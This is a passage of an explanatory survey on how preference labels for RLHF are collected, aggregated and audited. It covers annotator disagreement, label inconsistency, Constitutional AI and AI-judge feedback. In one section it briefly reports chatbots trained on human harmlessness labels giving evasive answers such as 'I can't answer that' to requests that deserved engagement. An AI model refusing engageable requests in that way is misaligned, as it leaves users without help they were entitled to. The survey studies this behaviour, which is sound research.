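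The team scored each choice 0, 0.5 or 1 on the relevant scale and averaged each person's scores. In every country, people's scores varied widely on both scales. The team then had 21 models answer the same prompts and used an AI judge to place their responses on the scales. In English, nearly all the models fell on the secular side of one scale and the self-expressive side of the other, in a region that covered only 41% of the human scores.

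Some of this contrast comes from how the team calculated the scores. About 14 of each person's 20 prompts concerned the two scales, so a person's score on either one averages seven choices or fewer. Someone choosing at random among the three selected responses would score 0.5 on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.15, so even a population with no preferences would look varied. The models' scores average over all the prompts, so they would vary less. The more convincing result is that the models cluster on one side, which random choice doesn't explain.

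People differed far more within countries than between them. The researchers suggest this may be because the prompts were everyday and non-political. On prompts like these, replacing American annotators with Brazilian ones would probably reverse few majority labels. The groups in the necklace example may therefore be real but have little to do with nationality.

The models' similarity also limits what annotators can express. On average, only 15% of sets of four ordinary samples from a model included a traditional response. Annotators who would prefer one usually can't choose it, and the dataset then doesn't record their disagreement. When the researchers asked a model to write four responses representing diverse values, the figure rose to 60%.

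They used this method to build the Community Alignment dataset, which contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 paid annotators in the same five countries. The instructions told annotators to "rely solely on your own opinion and personal preferences" and to ignore what the company might value. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so the dataset shows where they disagreed.

Even Meta had difficulty recruiting a representative group. In India, 69% of the annotators were men. Annotators over 55 often needed help by video call, and everyone had to know some English because the instructions were in English. The team selected a subset of 2,215 people balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, but could not balance it by education.

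### Ways to keep disagreement in the data

The simplest remedy is to release every annotator's label along with the majority label. If each label carries a pseudonymous ID, researchers can also see whether the same people are repeatedly in the minority. A detailed profile attached to dozens of opinions may identify someone even without a name, so annotators need to know what the developer will publish. Kirk and colleagues obtained informed consent and let participants skip any demographic question. Meta told its annotators to leave names and other identifying details out of their answers.

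A developer can also train a reward model to predict a distribution of opinions. The model from Zhang, Wang and colleagues predicts an average reward and a variance for each response, so the difference in reward between two responses follows a bell curve. The area under the curve within 0.5 of zero gives the predicted share of ties, and the areas beyond 1.5 on either side give the predicted shares of significant preferences.

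Suppose two responses have the same average reward. If the standard deviation of the difference is 0.5, the model predicts that 68% of annotators will call a tie and almost nobody will strongly prefer either one. If the standard deviation is 2, it predicts 20% ties, with 23% strongly preferring each response. An ordinary reward model would give the two responses equal scores in both cases, so it couldn't distinguish indifference from conflict.

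This method needs several labels per pair but no information about who gave them. On MultiPref, it predicted annotators' choices as accurately as an ordinary reward model (66.4% against 66.3%) and better identified pairs on which annotators had significant preferences in opposite directions. Given one such pair and one on which annotators agreed, it ranked the divided pair as more contentious 61.5% of the time, against 45.8% for the ordinary model. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, so the method still detects divided pairs poorly.

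In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) train several reward models together so that the share favouring each response matches the share of annotators who do. If annotators split 60–40 between two responses, three of five equally weighted reward models should favour the more popular one. A Bradley-Terry model can also predict a 60–40 split, but reinforcement learning then pushes the chatbot towards whichever response has the higher score. With several reward models, the developer can train a chatbot on each, then show users several answers, let them choose a chatbot, or pick one at random in proportion to its reward model's weight. In tests on four datasets, two to four reward models often matched the votes better than any single fixed ranking could.

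However, different groups of annotators can produce the same vote shares. Suppose annotators split 50–50 on every pair among responses A, B and C. Half may rank them A, B, C and the other half C, B, A, in which case B is nobody's favourite. Or all six possible rankings may be equally common, in which case B is the favourite of a third of annotators. Halpern and colleagues therefore don't claim to recover the real groups.

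To fit a separate reward model to each real group, a developer needs either demographic data or enough labels from each person to sort annotators by their choices. Both require more from annotators, and some will refuse. In Community Alignment, 18% of the American annotators declined to give their ethnicity. Small groups may also provide too few labels to train on. Halpern and colleagues add that people who match on every recorded trait can still disagree sharply, so a model for each demographic group would still favor the majority view within that group over the minority's.

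### Whose labels should count

A developer using any of these methods must still decide which people to include and how much weight to give them. Zhang, Milli and colleagues used two populations in a single project. Their survey represented the general public, but they wanted the dataset's annotators to resemble people who already use generative AI. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, argue that labels should represent a system's end users, but a widely used chatbot also affects people who never open it. A developer could weight people's preferences using a census, its customer records or the kind of public consultation that some companies have held on model rules, and each could produce a different majority.

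The best reply is that majority voting also involves choosing how much weight each group gets, but makes the choice harder to see. A developer that hires 70% of its annotators from group A has given that group 70% of the weight, probably without discussing it. If the developer keeps each label and a record of the annotator's group, anyone with access can recalculate the result for an equal mix and find that support for the short response falls from 65% to 55%. They can then argue about the weights, although they can't determine from the data which weights are fair.

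Some minority preferences may also deserve no weight. One MultiPref prompt asks for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet, and an annotator who prefers the response that lists some may be wrong. Halpern and colleagues show that a developer can remove extreme reward models and still match the votes almost as accurately. But they define "extreme" by how often a reward model disagrees with the population, so removing these models could also exclude a reasonable minority that the method was meant to protect. They accept that on highly contested issues a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer than reproducing the split in opinion.

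Other disagreement is error, as defenders of majority voting point out, and Kraus and Kroll agree that every labelling task contains some error. They suggest treating disagreement as noise when a task has one observable answer, such as counting a name in a document, and as information when people must draw on their own beliefs, such as identifying sexist language. This distinction works less well for preference labels, because a single response can contain a wrong date and also be longer than some people like.

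Developers can remove some errors without removing dissent. During training, Meta gave Community Alignment's annotators occasional tests in which only one response was relevant. For example, if the prompt asked for a school science essay, the other responses might be a recipe, a joke and advice on booking a cruise. Choosing the recipe can't reflect a difference in values. Meta removed anyone who failed twice. OpenAI kept the annotators who agreed most with its researchers, which could have excluded careful people with different tastes. Meta's tests avoid that problem but catch only very careless annotators.

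For closer pairs, a developer could ask the outvoted annotators to judge the same pair again a few weeks later, in the same format. Most of those who slipped should change their label, while those with a settled preference should repeat it.

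## The view that many labels do not measure a preference

Annotators who change their label when they see a pair again may have had no preference either time, rather than having made a mistake the first time. They may have picked a response because the task required one. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that this happens often in RLHF data, and that developers should check whether a label records a preference before deciding how to combine it with others. Majority voting and separate reward models for different groups cannot repair such labels, because both methods rest on the assumption that each annotator had a preference.

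Researchers who make this argument still expect most annotators to have a stable preference when one response is clearly better. They are more worried about open-ended judgements on matters such as harm, political neutrality or emotional support.

### What survey researchers found

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that people's answers to some political questions correlated little with the answers they gave months later. Many people seemed to have no opinion, and later researchers suggested that they answered anyway to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Survey researchers call such answers non-attitudes. Adding an "I don't know" option to a survey can change the distribution of answers a lot. A labeling interface that lets people choose one of two responses, or perhaps a tie, has no equivalent option.

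Other answers reflect real considerations but depend on which ones come to mind. The psychologist Paul Slovic called this the construction of preference. He and Sarah Lichtenstein had shown in 1971 that people may choose one gamble over another and then put a higher price on the one they rejected. People also choose differently depending on whether they read of a "90% survival rate" or a "10% mortality rate". Constructed preferences would help explain why the students in Dsouza and Kovatchev's study so often changed their answer when the format changed.

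Annotators with firm preferences can also disagree because they interpret the question differently. Suppose a user has failed an exam and asks what to do, and one response explains how to resit while the other offers comfort. Two annotators might agree that the first is more informative and the second more supportive, but disagree about which is more helpful because one takes "helpful" to mean informative and the other takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Psychologists say that a question lacks measurement invariance if it measures different things in different groups. A developer who saw only the labels might train two reward models to represent the annotators' values, when a clearer question would have removed the disagreement.

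Ghafouri and colleagues sort annotators' answers into four classes and propose a remedy for each.

| Class | Example from PRISM | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | One participant scored the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 | Exclude the answer or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | A neutral answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model got 87 and 54 | Improve the question and interpret the answer with caution |
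| Measurement artifact | A response that only repeated the user's message got 47 and 1 | Fix the task or screen annotators |
| Genuine preference | A response agreeing with a political statement got 63 and 85 | Train on it and represent differences between people |

The last example is borderline. The researchers think this participant had a real but unsettled view about whether a chatbot should agree with political statements.

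### Repeated scores in PRISM

To look for inconsistency in PRISM, the team searched for pairs of similar prompts where the same participant had scored a response to each. They used a language model to convert each prompt into a list of numbers (an embedding) and treated prompts with very close embeddings as similar. In 136 of the 683 pairs (20%), the participant's two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100.

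Many of these differences may be ordinary preferences. The search matched pairs by prompt, and only 65 of the 136 pairs also had the same response. If a participant scores two different answers to the same question 20 points apart, that difference is what a preference dataset is supposed to record. The paper also reports that the median PRISM participant was inconsistent on 56% of similar pairs. That figure appears to come from a much wider search in an appendix, which found 43,933 pairs. Most of the additional pairs are probably different models' answers to the same opening message.

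The team then kept only the 44 pairs in which the prompt, the response and the model were identical. In these pairs, the scores differed by 35 points on average and by as much as 90. They classified 25 pairs as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as measurement artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference.

These cases show that people sometimes score the same text very differently, but they can't be used to estimate how often this happens, because the team selected them for inconsistency. The filter also ignored the rest of the conversation. One participant scored a "You're welcome" message 100 and 50, which would make sense if it followed good advice the first time and poor advice the second. The coding rules also partly determined the classes. The researchers called a case a non-attitude when they could think of no plausible preference about it, so unsurprisingly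 they put all 18 greetings and similar exchanges in that class.

### Reworded requests in PluriHarms

The second dataset, *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), contains ratings from 100 people in the United States of how harmful it would be for a chatbot to answer each of 150 prompts, on a scale from 0 to 100. Nobody rated the same prompt twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues again used embeddings to find similar prompts, with a looser threshold than for PRISM. They found only seven pairs, which gave 673 comparisons across all the annotators. In 240 of these (36%), the annotator's two ratings differed by at least 15 points.

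The 36% figure is too high as a measure of inconsistency. In four of the seven pairs, the researchers judged one prompt to be more harmful than the other. By the definitions in their appendix, about 106 of the 240 differences come from annotators who rated that prompt higher, as the researchers expected.

Narrower counts give better evidence. On the four unequal pairs, annotators rated the milder prompt more than 15 points higher in 31 of 392 comparisons (8%). On the three pairs the researchers considered equivalent, ratings differed by more than 30 points in 47 of 281 comparisons (17%).

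| Equivalent pair | Average rating, wording A | Average rating, wording B | More than 30 points apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5% |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22% |
| Overriding a reactor's controls | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24% |

The most extreme annotator gave one version of the reactor request a score of 100 and the other 0. In a small follow-up survey, about two of 15 participants changed a score by at least 15 points when the wording changed.

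One researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and it is doubtful that the two app prompts are. Wording A is a question about how a security researcher would find weaknesses "without exploiting them", while wording B is a request for "detailed steps" without that assurance. In a non-equivalent pair about self-injury, the same researcher counted a similar assurance as a good reason for a lower harm rating.

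### Removing the inconsistent annotators

The paper's abstract states that filtering out high-inconsistency annotators reverses the majority harm label on 18.6% of prompts and shifts average ratings by over 13 points. The team grouped the prompts into themes such as privacy or self-harm. They compared how much each annotator's ratings varied within a theme with how much random sets of that annotator's ratings varied, and split the annotators at the median. They repeatedly drew five annotators for each prompt and took a majority vote on whether it scored above 50.

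The appendix supports smaller effects. The majority label changed on 17 of the 150 prompts (11%) when the team used only the more consistent half of the annotators, and on 11 prompts when they used only the less consistent half. The total is close to 18.6% only if the two counts are added. Some of these changes would probably occur with any random half of the annotators, because close majorities are easy to reverse. The 13 points are the gap between the two halves, so dropping one half would move the overall average by about 6.6 points.

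More seriously, annotators can score as inconsistent because they distinguish harmless prompts from dangerous ones. Li and colleagues deliberately wrote prompts on the same subject that ranged from harmless to dangerous. An annotator who gives 5 to a question about buying a gun legally and 95 to one about smuggling guns will vary more within that theme than one who gives 80 to both. The more "consistent" annotators also rated prompts as more harmful overall, which could mean that some of them were reacting to the subject and ignoring the request. The labels left after filtering may therefore be no better. Ghafouri and colleagues did not train a model on the filtered ratings, and they leave open whether filtering would improve one.

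### Choices on two occasions

Both datasets contain ratings rather than choices, and a participant may score everything 20 points lower on a bad day and still have the same favourite. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how chatbots should use what they remember about a user, tested whether people repeat their choices. Ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days and favoured the same response in 68% of them. When their original preference was slight, they did so in 17 of 29 cases, which is hard to distinguish from chance. Some participants may have switched to "about the same", which the study also counts as a failure to repeat the preference.

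Ten people are too few to settle much. But if people generally agree with themselves only 68% of the time, that inconsistency alone could produce the similar agreement rates between different people in the OpenAI and Anthropic projects, even if their values did not differ.

### Whether annotators were paying attention

Carelessness is a simpler explanation for inconsistency, but Ghafouri and colleagues reply that the inconsistency persists among annotators who passed attention checks. PluriHarms included three such checks, each an instruction to give a rating within a certain range, and Li and colleagues excluded the eight of 108 people who failed any of them. The remaining annotators rated clearly harmful prompts 92 on average and clearly benign ones 7. However, three checks mainly catch people who are careless most of the time. Someone who stops reading on one prompt in ten would still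 pass all three at least 0.9³ = 73% of the time.

The differences between the three equivalent pairs are a better reply. A random click is more likely to land more than 30 points from a rating of 6 than from a rating of 48. If random clicks were the main cause, the Goldman Sachs pair should have the most large gaps, but it has the fewest. Carelessness may explain the 5% on that pair, but something else must explain most of the 22% and 24% on the technical pairs. Annotators who didn't know what boron does in a reactor may have had little basis for any rating.

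de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing How Annotators Think*, examined attention more directly. They blurred the text of 1,000 pairs from Anthropic's 2022 dataset, so that annotators had to move a mouse over the words to read them. Three people judged each pair, from a total of 300 participants.

Annotators often decided before they had finished reading. On average they skipped about 22 words of the response they rejected and 16 of the one they chose, mostly near the end, where they could miss an error. But skipping did not predict disagreement. Annotators who agreed with each other read 58% of the words, and those who disagreed read 57%. (Even someone who read everything would score below 100%, because people barely pause on words like "a".) Those who disagreed read more slowly and were more likely to go back and forth between the two responses, which looks more like hesitation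 than carelessness. Difficult pairs could cause both the hesitation and the disagreement. The annotators also read through a moving window, which is less natural than ordinary reading.

The participants reread a passage in 54% of trials. They reread the chosen response more often than the rejected one (38% against 25%), perhaps as a final check. Rereading was more common among annotators who agreed.

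The study also nearly repeated Anthropic's labelling with new annotators, using instructions adapted from the originals. Their labels matched the original ones only 59% of the time, though the blurred text and changed instructions may explain some of the mismatch.

### Noise models and averaging

Another objection is that statistical tools for this already exist. A reward model can include a term for each annotator's reliability or leniency and treat some items as harder than others. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that their four classes need different remedies, and that inconsistency in PluriHarms leans towards lower harm ratings, which standard noise models handle poorly. The second point is weak, because a leniency term could absorb much of that lean.

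The need for different remedies is the better point, because no model can identify the right remedy from one answer per person. An annotator who once chose the comforting response to the failed exam may have valued comfort, misread the task or guessed, and the label would be the same. Repeated answers would help distinguish these cases. The paper accepts that if someone chooses a response in 75% of contexts, a developer can reasonably treat that as a weak preference and train on it.

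The PluriHarms ratings are not mostly noise either. Li and colleagues found that safety models predicted a person's ratings better when given examples of that person's other ratings. Some of the improvement could come from learning whether the person tends to rate everything high or low, but purely random ratings would have produced no improvement.

Averaging over many labels, which defenders of current practice also rely on, removes some inconsistencies but not others. In the table of equivalent pairs, 22% of annotators changed their rating by more than 30 points on the app pair, but the changes cancelled out and the two averages were almost equal. On the reactor pair, the wording moved the average by 15 points, and more annotators would only make the estimate of that shift more precise.

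Non-attitudes may therefore be the least harmful of the faults for training. If annotators choose at random between two adequate greetings, the reward model learns to score them about equally, which is correct. Preferences that many annotators construct in the same way are likely to do more harm, as the length-based label flips did.

### Changes in annotators' state during work

Working conditions could also bias many annotators' labels in the same direction. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that annotators under sustained stress may come to prefer responses that immediately validate the user's feelings. They propose a method for testing this hypothesis but report no data. Their evidence of stress comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling, with little from preference labelling.

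They use arithmetic to show why such a shift would survive averaging. Suppose annotators produce a fifth of the labels while stressed, and stress makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose the comforting response. That response's share of the votes rises by 0.2 × 15 = 3 points, however many labels the developer buys. If the votes would otherwise split evenly, this creates a Bradley-Terry score difference of 0.12. Reinforcement learning can then enlarge the effect. With a weight τ of 0.1 on the KL penalty, ideal training would multiply the odds of the comforting response by e^(0.12/0.1), or about 3.3.

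Shared conditions would also make the bias harder to measure. In one of the paper's examples, 1,000 annotators work in groups of 200, and their labels have a correlation of 0.1 within each group. Their labels provide only as much information as those of 48 independent annotators.

A developer with timestamps and annotator IDs could check whether labels drift during a session or after a run of distressing prompts. The hypothesis would lose support if no drift remained after accounting for the topic, the model version and changes to the guidelines. Outsiders can only examine finished models, so the paper proposes that they use 200 prompts, some about grief or loneliness and others neutral, and measure how early and how strongly each response validates the user.

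The planned pilot would apply these measures to three training stages of Tulu 3, an open model. Because the stages differ in data and training methods, the pilot can't show that annotators' stress caused any difference between them. GPT-4o supplied the preference ratings for the model's newly generated comparisons, so no annotator's mood could have directly affected those ratings. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk intend the pilot only to test whether the measures work.

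### Which checks detect which fault

Each of the faults requires a different check.

| Check | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Show the same item again later | Non-attitudes and careless answers |
| Show the same item in different words | Constructed preferences |
| Show the same two responses in reverse order | Choices based on position or minimal effort |
| Compare answers to related items across groups | Different readings of the criterion |
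| Interview annotators | Different readings of the criterion |

Ghafouri and colleagues recommend starting by repeating 5% to 8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items between the original and the repeat. In their example, this adds $250 to a $5,000 project. They suggest 15 to 20 repeats per person. With 20 repeats, the estimate for someone who is 80% consistent has a standard error of nine percentage points. That is precise enough to distinguish that person from someone guessing, but not to rank most annotators. Repeats within one session would miss an effect of stress if the annotator was equally stressed both times.

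More thorough checks cost more. The paper suggests writing a second wording for 10% to 15% of items. For important datasets, it recommends relabelling 20% to 30% of items after a week or two and interviewing 10 to 20 annotators, which adds at least 50% to the cost. Developers can't avoid these checks by hiring more selectively, because age, education, politics and psychological traits predicted almost none of the variation in how inconsistently annotators labelled.

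Repeating, rewording or reversing a comparison does not reveal a stable misreading. An annotator who takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will choose the resit advice every time, whatever the wording or order. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) shows that consistent annotators can still disagree. Its annotators rated how similar two responses were, and their ratings were highly stable when they saw the pairs again in reverse order. But they agreed only weakly with each other about similarity of meaning, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.33, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. They may have had different ideas of what counts as the same meaning.

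Giving more weight to consistent participants can make a misreading more influential. *RobotEQ 3.0* (2026), a benchmark for robots' social behaviour, gives more weight to participants who give the same answers when 20 scenarios are repeated. This reduces the influence of people who guess, but someone who misunderstands the question the same way each time keeps full weight.

To find a stable misreading, a developer has to ask annotators what they meant. The developer can, for example, replace "Which response is more helpful?" with separate questions about which is more informative and which is more supportive. If annotators agree on both, they originally disagreed about what "helpful" means or about which quality matters more, and an interview can establish which. An annotator's interpretation is a misreading only if the developer had a particular meaning in mind. Kirk and colleagues did not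 set a particular meaning for PRISM, so a participant who valued comfort over information had not misread anything.

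## The view that AI feedback makes labels consistent and their rules visible

Supporters of AI feedback (RLAIF) argue that it makes labels easier to repeat and question because the developer can save the AI judge's written instructions. With a human annotator, the developer can learn how they interpreted "helpful" only by asking, and by then the annotator may have left the project. An AI judge also has leanings that nobody wrote down, but its instructions remain available to check.

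The record of an AI judge consists of the model, the prompt and the principles. Anyone who has all three can run the judge again on the same pairs and should get the same labels, apart from small differences caused by details such as batch size. Reproducing a human-labeled dataset means hiring and training a second team, which may explain why nobody seems to have published an attempt.

A developer can also change only one part of the judge. If it suspects that the word "polite" in a principle makes the judge favour long answers, it can delete the word, relabel every pair, and count how many labels change and in which direction. If human annotators relabelled the pairs under the revised principle, some labels would change for other reasons, because the annotators might be new, remember the pairs, or judge less carefully that day.

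The same AI judge can then label ten million pairs without a change of vendor or a drift in standards. This consistency doesn't make the labels good, since a judge that always picked the longer response would be just as consistent. But a developer can find and correct that fault much faster in an AI judge than in a human workforce.

### Constitutional AI step by step

According to Lambert, Anthropic's Constitutional AI is the earliest documented large-scale use of synthetic data for RLHF. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) observe in *Constitutional AI* that nobody can summarise the combined effect of tens of thousands of human labels, even when a developer publishes them. They wrote 16 short principles about harmlessness instead.

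The method starts with a chatbot trained only to be helpful, which will usually comply with harmful requests. In the paper's example, a user wants to get into a neighbour's wifi and the chatbot recommends an app. The researchers then give it a written instruction to identify anything harmful or illegal in that response, and it writes a critique about privacy and the law. They next instruct it to rewrite the response, and in the new version it advises against the idea. The researchers ran four rounds of critique and revision on each of 182,831 prompts, drawing a principle at random for each round. They then trained a new model on the revisions, mixed with ordinary helpful responses.

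The critiques were meant to make the reasoning easier to follow, but many were inaccurate or overstated, even when the revision improved the response. In large models, asking for a revision without a critique worked almost as well. A readable critique is therefore weak evidence of why a response changed.

Preference labels come in at the next stage. The revised model writes two responses to a harmful prompt. A separate language model, the judge, receives the conversation, one principle drawn at random, and the two responses marked A and B. One of the principles asks which response "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The researchers don't ask the judge to write out a verdict. They read the probabilities it assigns to the answers "A" and "B" and rescale them to add up to 1:

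label for A = P(A) / (P(A) + P(B))

If the judge gives A a probability of 0.45 and B a probability of 0.15, the label for A is 0.75. This is called a soft label, while a hard label would simply record that A won. The preference model (Anthropic's name for a reward model) then learns from the penalty

−[t × log q + (1 − t) × log(1 − q)]

where t is the soft label and q is the probability that the preference model gives to A winning. The penalty is smallest when q equals t, so a label of 0.75 trains the two scores towards a difference of 1.1. A hard label would keep pushing them apart without limit. Soft labels thus keep the strength of a preference, which most developers throw away when the labels come from people. Bai and colleagues got much better results with soft labels than with hard ones, probably because the judge's probabilities were fairly well calibrated: when it was 75% confident,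 it was right about 75% of the time.

They also tried letting the judge reason in writing before it chose. This made larger models considerably more accurate, but the judge usually named a winner by the end of its reasoning, so its probabilities were close to 0 or 1. Training on these labels made the chatbot's responses more extreme. The team therefore limited the labels to between 0.4 and 0.6, which capped the target score difference between two responses at about 0.4. This kept the information about which response won but removed most of the information about how clearly it won.

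Drawing principles at random makes the labels harder to reproduce. Suppose that, for one pair of responses, ten of the 16 principles favour response A and six favour B. Two runs with separate draws would pick the same winner only 53% of the time, because (10/16)² + (6/16)² = 0.53. A developer that logs the principle used for each label avoids this problem and can also look up the rule behind any label it later thinks is wrong.

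### What stayed human in Constitutional AI

The paper's abstract describes the list of principles as the only human oversight, but this applies only to harmlessness. The preference model learned from 182,831 AI comparisons about harm and 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness, so people supplied 43% of its labels. The chatbot that wrote the first responses had also learned from human helpfulness labels. People wrote the worked examples shown to the AI judge and 42,496 of the harmful prompts, and crowdworkers evaluated the finished models.

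Those crowdworkers found the new chatbots less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than ones trained on human labels for both qualities. The comparison wasn't entirely fair, because the older chatbots had learned from labels made under a different instruction from the one used to judge them. When Anthropic collected its human harmlessness labels, it asked workers to choose the more harmless response, and they often chose evasive answers such as "I can't answer that". For the evaluation, it told workers that if both responses were equally harmless, they should prefer one that engaged with the request and explained the objection.

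This flaw is also a good argument for AI feedback. Once Anthropic decided that evasion was bad, its human labels were out of date, and replacing them would have meant collecting new ones. With an AI judge, it could edit the principles and rerun the labelling. The team did something similar when its chatbots became preachy and began assuring users that they were "valid, valued, and cared for". It rewrote some principles to discourage accusatory or overblown responses, and behaviour seemed to improve, although the only evidence in the paper is the researchers' impression.

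### Human and AI labels on the same pairs

Constitutional AI changed the labels, the training data and the instructions together, so its results could not show what difference the source of the labels made. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2024), a Google study first released in 2023, isolated that difference. It used existing comparisons of Reddit summaries from OpenAI and of helpful and harmless dialogue from Anthropic. The team trained one reward model on the original human labels and another on new labels for the same datasets, generated by PaLM 2 Large, a general-purpose Google model. They gave PaLM 2 Large each pair in both orders and averaged the two results to cancel out any preference for a position.

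The researchers then used each reward model to train a copy of a much smaller PaLM 2 model. Human raters ranked the copies' responses against those of a supervised baseline trained on example responses without preference labels. For harmless dialogue, the raters instead marked each response as harmless or harmful.

| Task and measure | Trained on AI labels | Trained on human labels | AI labels that matched human labels |
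|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, preferred to baseline | 71% | 73% | 78% |
| Helpful dialogue, preferred to baseline | 63% | 64% | 69% |
| Harmless dialogue, rated harmless | 88% | 76% | 72% |

The baseline's harmless rate was 64%. In direct comparisons, raters preferred the model trained on AI feedback to the one trained on human feedback 50% of the time for summaries and 52% for helpful dialogue. Neither result differed significantly from an even split.

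The last column shows that the judge and the original annotators chose different responses on 31% of the helpful-dialogue pairs, so the two sets of labels were not interchangeable. A win rate may not reflect this difference, because it measures how much people like the finished model overall, and two models can be equally popular for different reasons. One might do better when users want detail and the other when they want a quick answer. Raters would split their votes 50–50 between two identical models, but also between two very different models that each pleased half of them.

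Both models had also learned to write longer summaries, averaging 164 and 161 characters against the baseline's 132. After a statistical adjustment for length, their win rates fell to 59% and 61%. More than half of each model's lead over a 50% win rate was therefore associated with length, which two otherwise different sets of labels could both have rewarded.

But the judge and the annotators could have had the same standards and still produced mismatched labels. Two labellers who each chose the answer favoured by their shared standards 81% of the time, with independent errors, would also disagree on 31% of pairs, and models trained on their labels could still be very similar. To find out whether the standards differed, researchers would need repeated human labels on the pairs where the judge and the annotators disagreed.

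Matching human labels more closely doesn't always lead to a better model. Lee and colleagues compared a short judging prompt with a detailed one that also asked for reasoning. The reward model trained with the short prompt agreed with held-out human preferences more often (77.9% against 74.2%), but raters preferred the summaries from the model trained with the detailed prompt 59% of the time.

The paper also compares the judge's 78% agreement on summaries with the 73% to 77% agreement that OpenAI reported among people. This favors the judge, because the 78% comes only from pairs on which the human annotator was highly confident. OpenAI's own researchers agreed with each other about 80% of the time on their easiest comparisons.

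Even this experiment would be hard to repeat exactly. Google offered the PaLM 2 models through its cloud service, and the paper warns that they were subject to change. When another company hosts the judge, reproducing its labels depends on that company keeping the same version available.

### What the labels cost

In the same study, Lee and colleagues estimated that an AI label cost $0.06 and a human label $0.67. The AI figure used GPT-4's 2023 prices and covered two passes over each pair, with about 830 input tokens and 61 tokens of reasoning per pass. The human figure came from the list price of a Google annotation service. Neither figure included set-up costs, and the human figure also left out annotator training.

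In *HRLAIF* (2024), the cost gap is much larger. Labelling one prompt with nine responses cost ¥0.32 with GPT-3.5 and about ¥150 for what appears to be human comparison of all 36 pairs. GPT-3.5's labels were noticeably less accurate on problem-solving prompts. A multi-step method for mathematics and multiple-choice questions raised overall accuracy by 9.75% and the cost to ¥0.35.

The low price of AI labels matters most after the first round of labelling, because it lets a developer afford to relabel when its principles change. Anthropic could have relabelled all its harmlessness comparisons under a revised principle for less than $2,000 at one cent a label, compared with more than $180,000 at a dollar each. A developer might well keep using labels it no longer agreed with rather than pay the higher price.

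The savings are smaller if people still have to check the AI judge. Lee and colleagues recommend trained human experts as the gold standard in medicine, law and employment, where an inherited bias could do serious harm. Liu, Shi and Sun also note that many systems keep some human supervision to maintain the quality of AI labels.

### Judges that score responses directly

Some training no longer produces stored preference labels. In a further experiment, Lee and colleagues removed the reward model and had the judge rate each new response from 1 to 10 during reinforcement learning. They averaged the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge assigned to each, so 60% on 7 and 40% on 8 gave a rating of 7.4. Raters preferred the resulting summaries 60% of the time to those from a model trained through a reward model with a judge of the same size. The judge can also continue to rate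 responses well as the chatbot changes, whereas a reward model is reliable only on responses like those it was trained on.

An auditor of such a system would have no dataset of comparisons to examine, only the judge, its prompt and any saved scores.

Judges have also improved since 2023, largely because developers now train models to reason at length before they answer. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng et al., 2025) reports results on JudgeBench, a set of difficult pairs in which one response is objectively correct. GPT-4o, which doesn't reason in this way, chose the correct response 59.8% of the time. o3-mini scored 74.8% at its lowest reasoning setting and 86.2% at its highest. From the lowest setting to the highest, its score rose from 83.3% to 100% on coding but only from 63.0% to 67.5% on knowledge questions.

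Reasoning helped less on questions of taste. J1-Llama-70B, a model trained to reason as a judge, beat GPT-4o by 72.9% to 67.1% on pairs with a correct answer, but scored 66.3% to GPT-4o's 67.7% on pairs that Arena visitors had voted on. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and today's are much stronger. But a judge can check a proof by working through it, and it has no similar procedure for finding out which of two wedding toasts most people would prefer.

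### Rubrics as rewards

A rubric replaces the question "Which response is better?" with several narrower ones. Whoever writes the rubric, often another model, can give each criterion a weight, and a program then combines the AI judge's marks, for example as

reward = (sum of the weights of the criteria met) / (sum of all the weights)

For the user who failed an exam, a rubric might give three points for explaining how to resit, two for acknowledging the user's disappointment and one for staying under 200 words. A short response that only explains resitting would score 4/6 = 0.67, and a short one that only comforts the user would score 3/6 = 0.50. If the developer raises the value of acknowledging disappointment to four points, the scores become 4/8 = 0.50 and 5/8 = 0.63, so the comforting response now scores higher without anyone having to judge either response again.

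The rubric expresses the importance of comfort as a number that other people can read and dispute, whereas a preference label would have recorded only which response won. It also gives the judge narrower questions, although "acknowledges the user's disappointment" still leaves some room for interpretation. The score covers only what the rubric lists, so a response with a dangerous error could get full marks if nobody thought to list that error.

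Rubrics have done well at comparing responses. On RewardBench 2, a harder version of RewardBench, two versions of a rubric-based judge called LMUnit scored 80.5% and 82.1%, ahead of Claude Opus 4 at 76.5%. The LMUnit judges were especially good at recognising when several answers were equally correct. The best Skywork model, trained on ordinary chosen-and-rejected pairs, scored higher still, at 86.5%. Rubrics make the basis of a score easier to inspect, but these results don't suggest that they always make the score more accurate.

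### Constitutions and specifications in current training

Developers now write longer statements of principle than the 16 instructions of 2022. In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude that explains the reasons for its principles at length. The company said that Claude uses the constitution to create training data, including rankings of possible responses. OpenAI's *Deliberative Alignment* (2024) describes a related method, in which a judge model with access to the company's safety specifications scores responses during reinforcement learning.

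Both companies have published versions of their principles, but connecting the text to a particular label is harder than it was in 2022. Then, the judge received one short principle at a time, and the developer could log which one. When a judge works from a long document, the developer can find out which passage affected a label only by removing passages and running the judge again.

The judge's training also influences how it applies the constitution, so publishing the constitution reveals only part of the rule behind the labels. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that preferences learned this way trace back to whatever did the labelling, including the judge's training data and principles, rather than to a sample of people.

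### Skywork-Reward-V2

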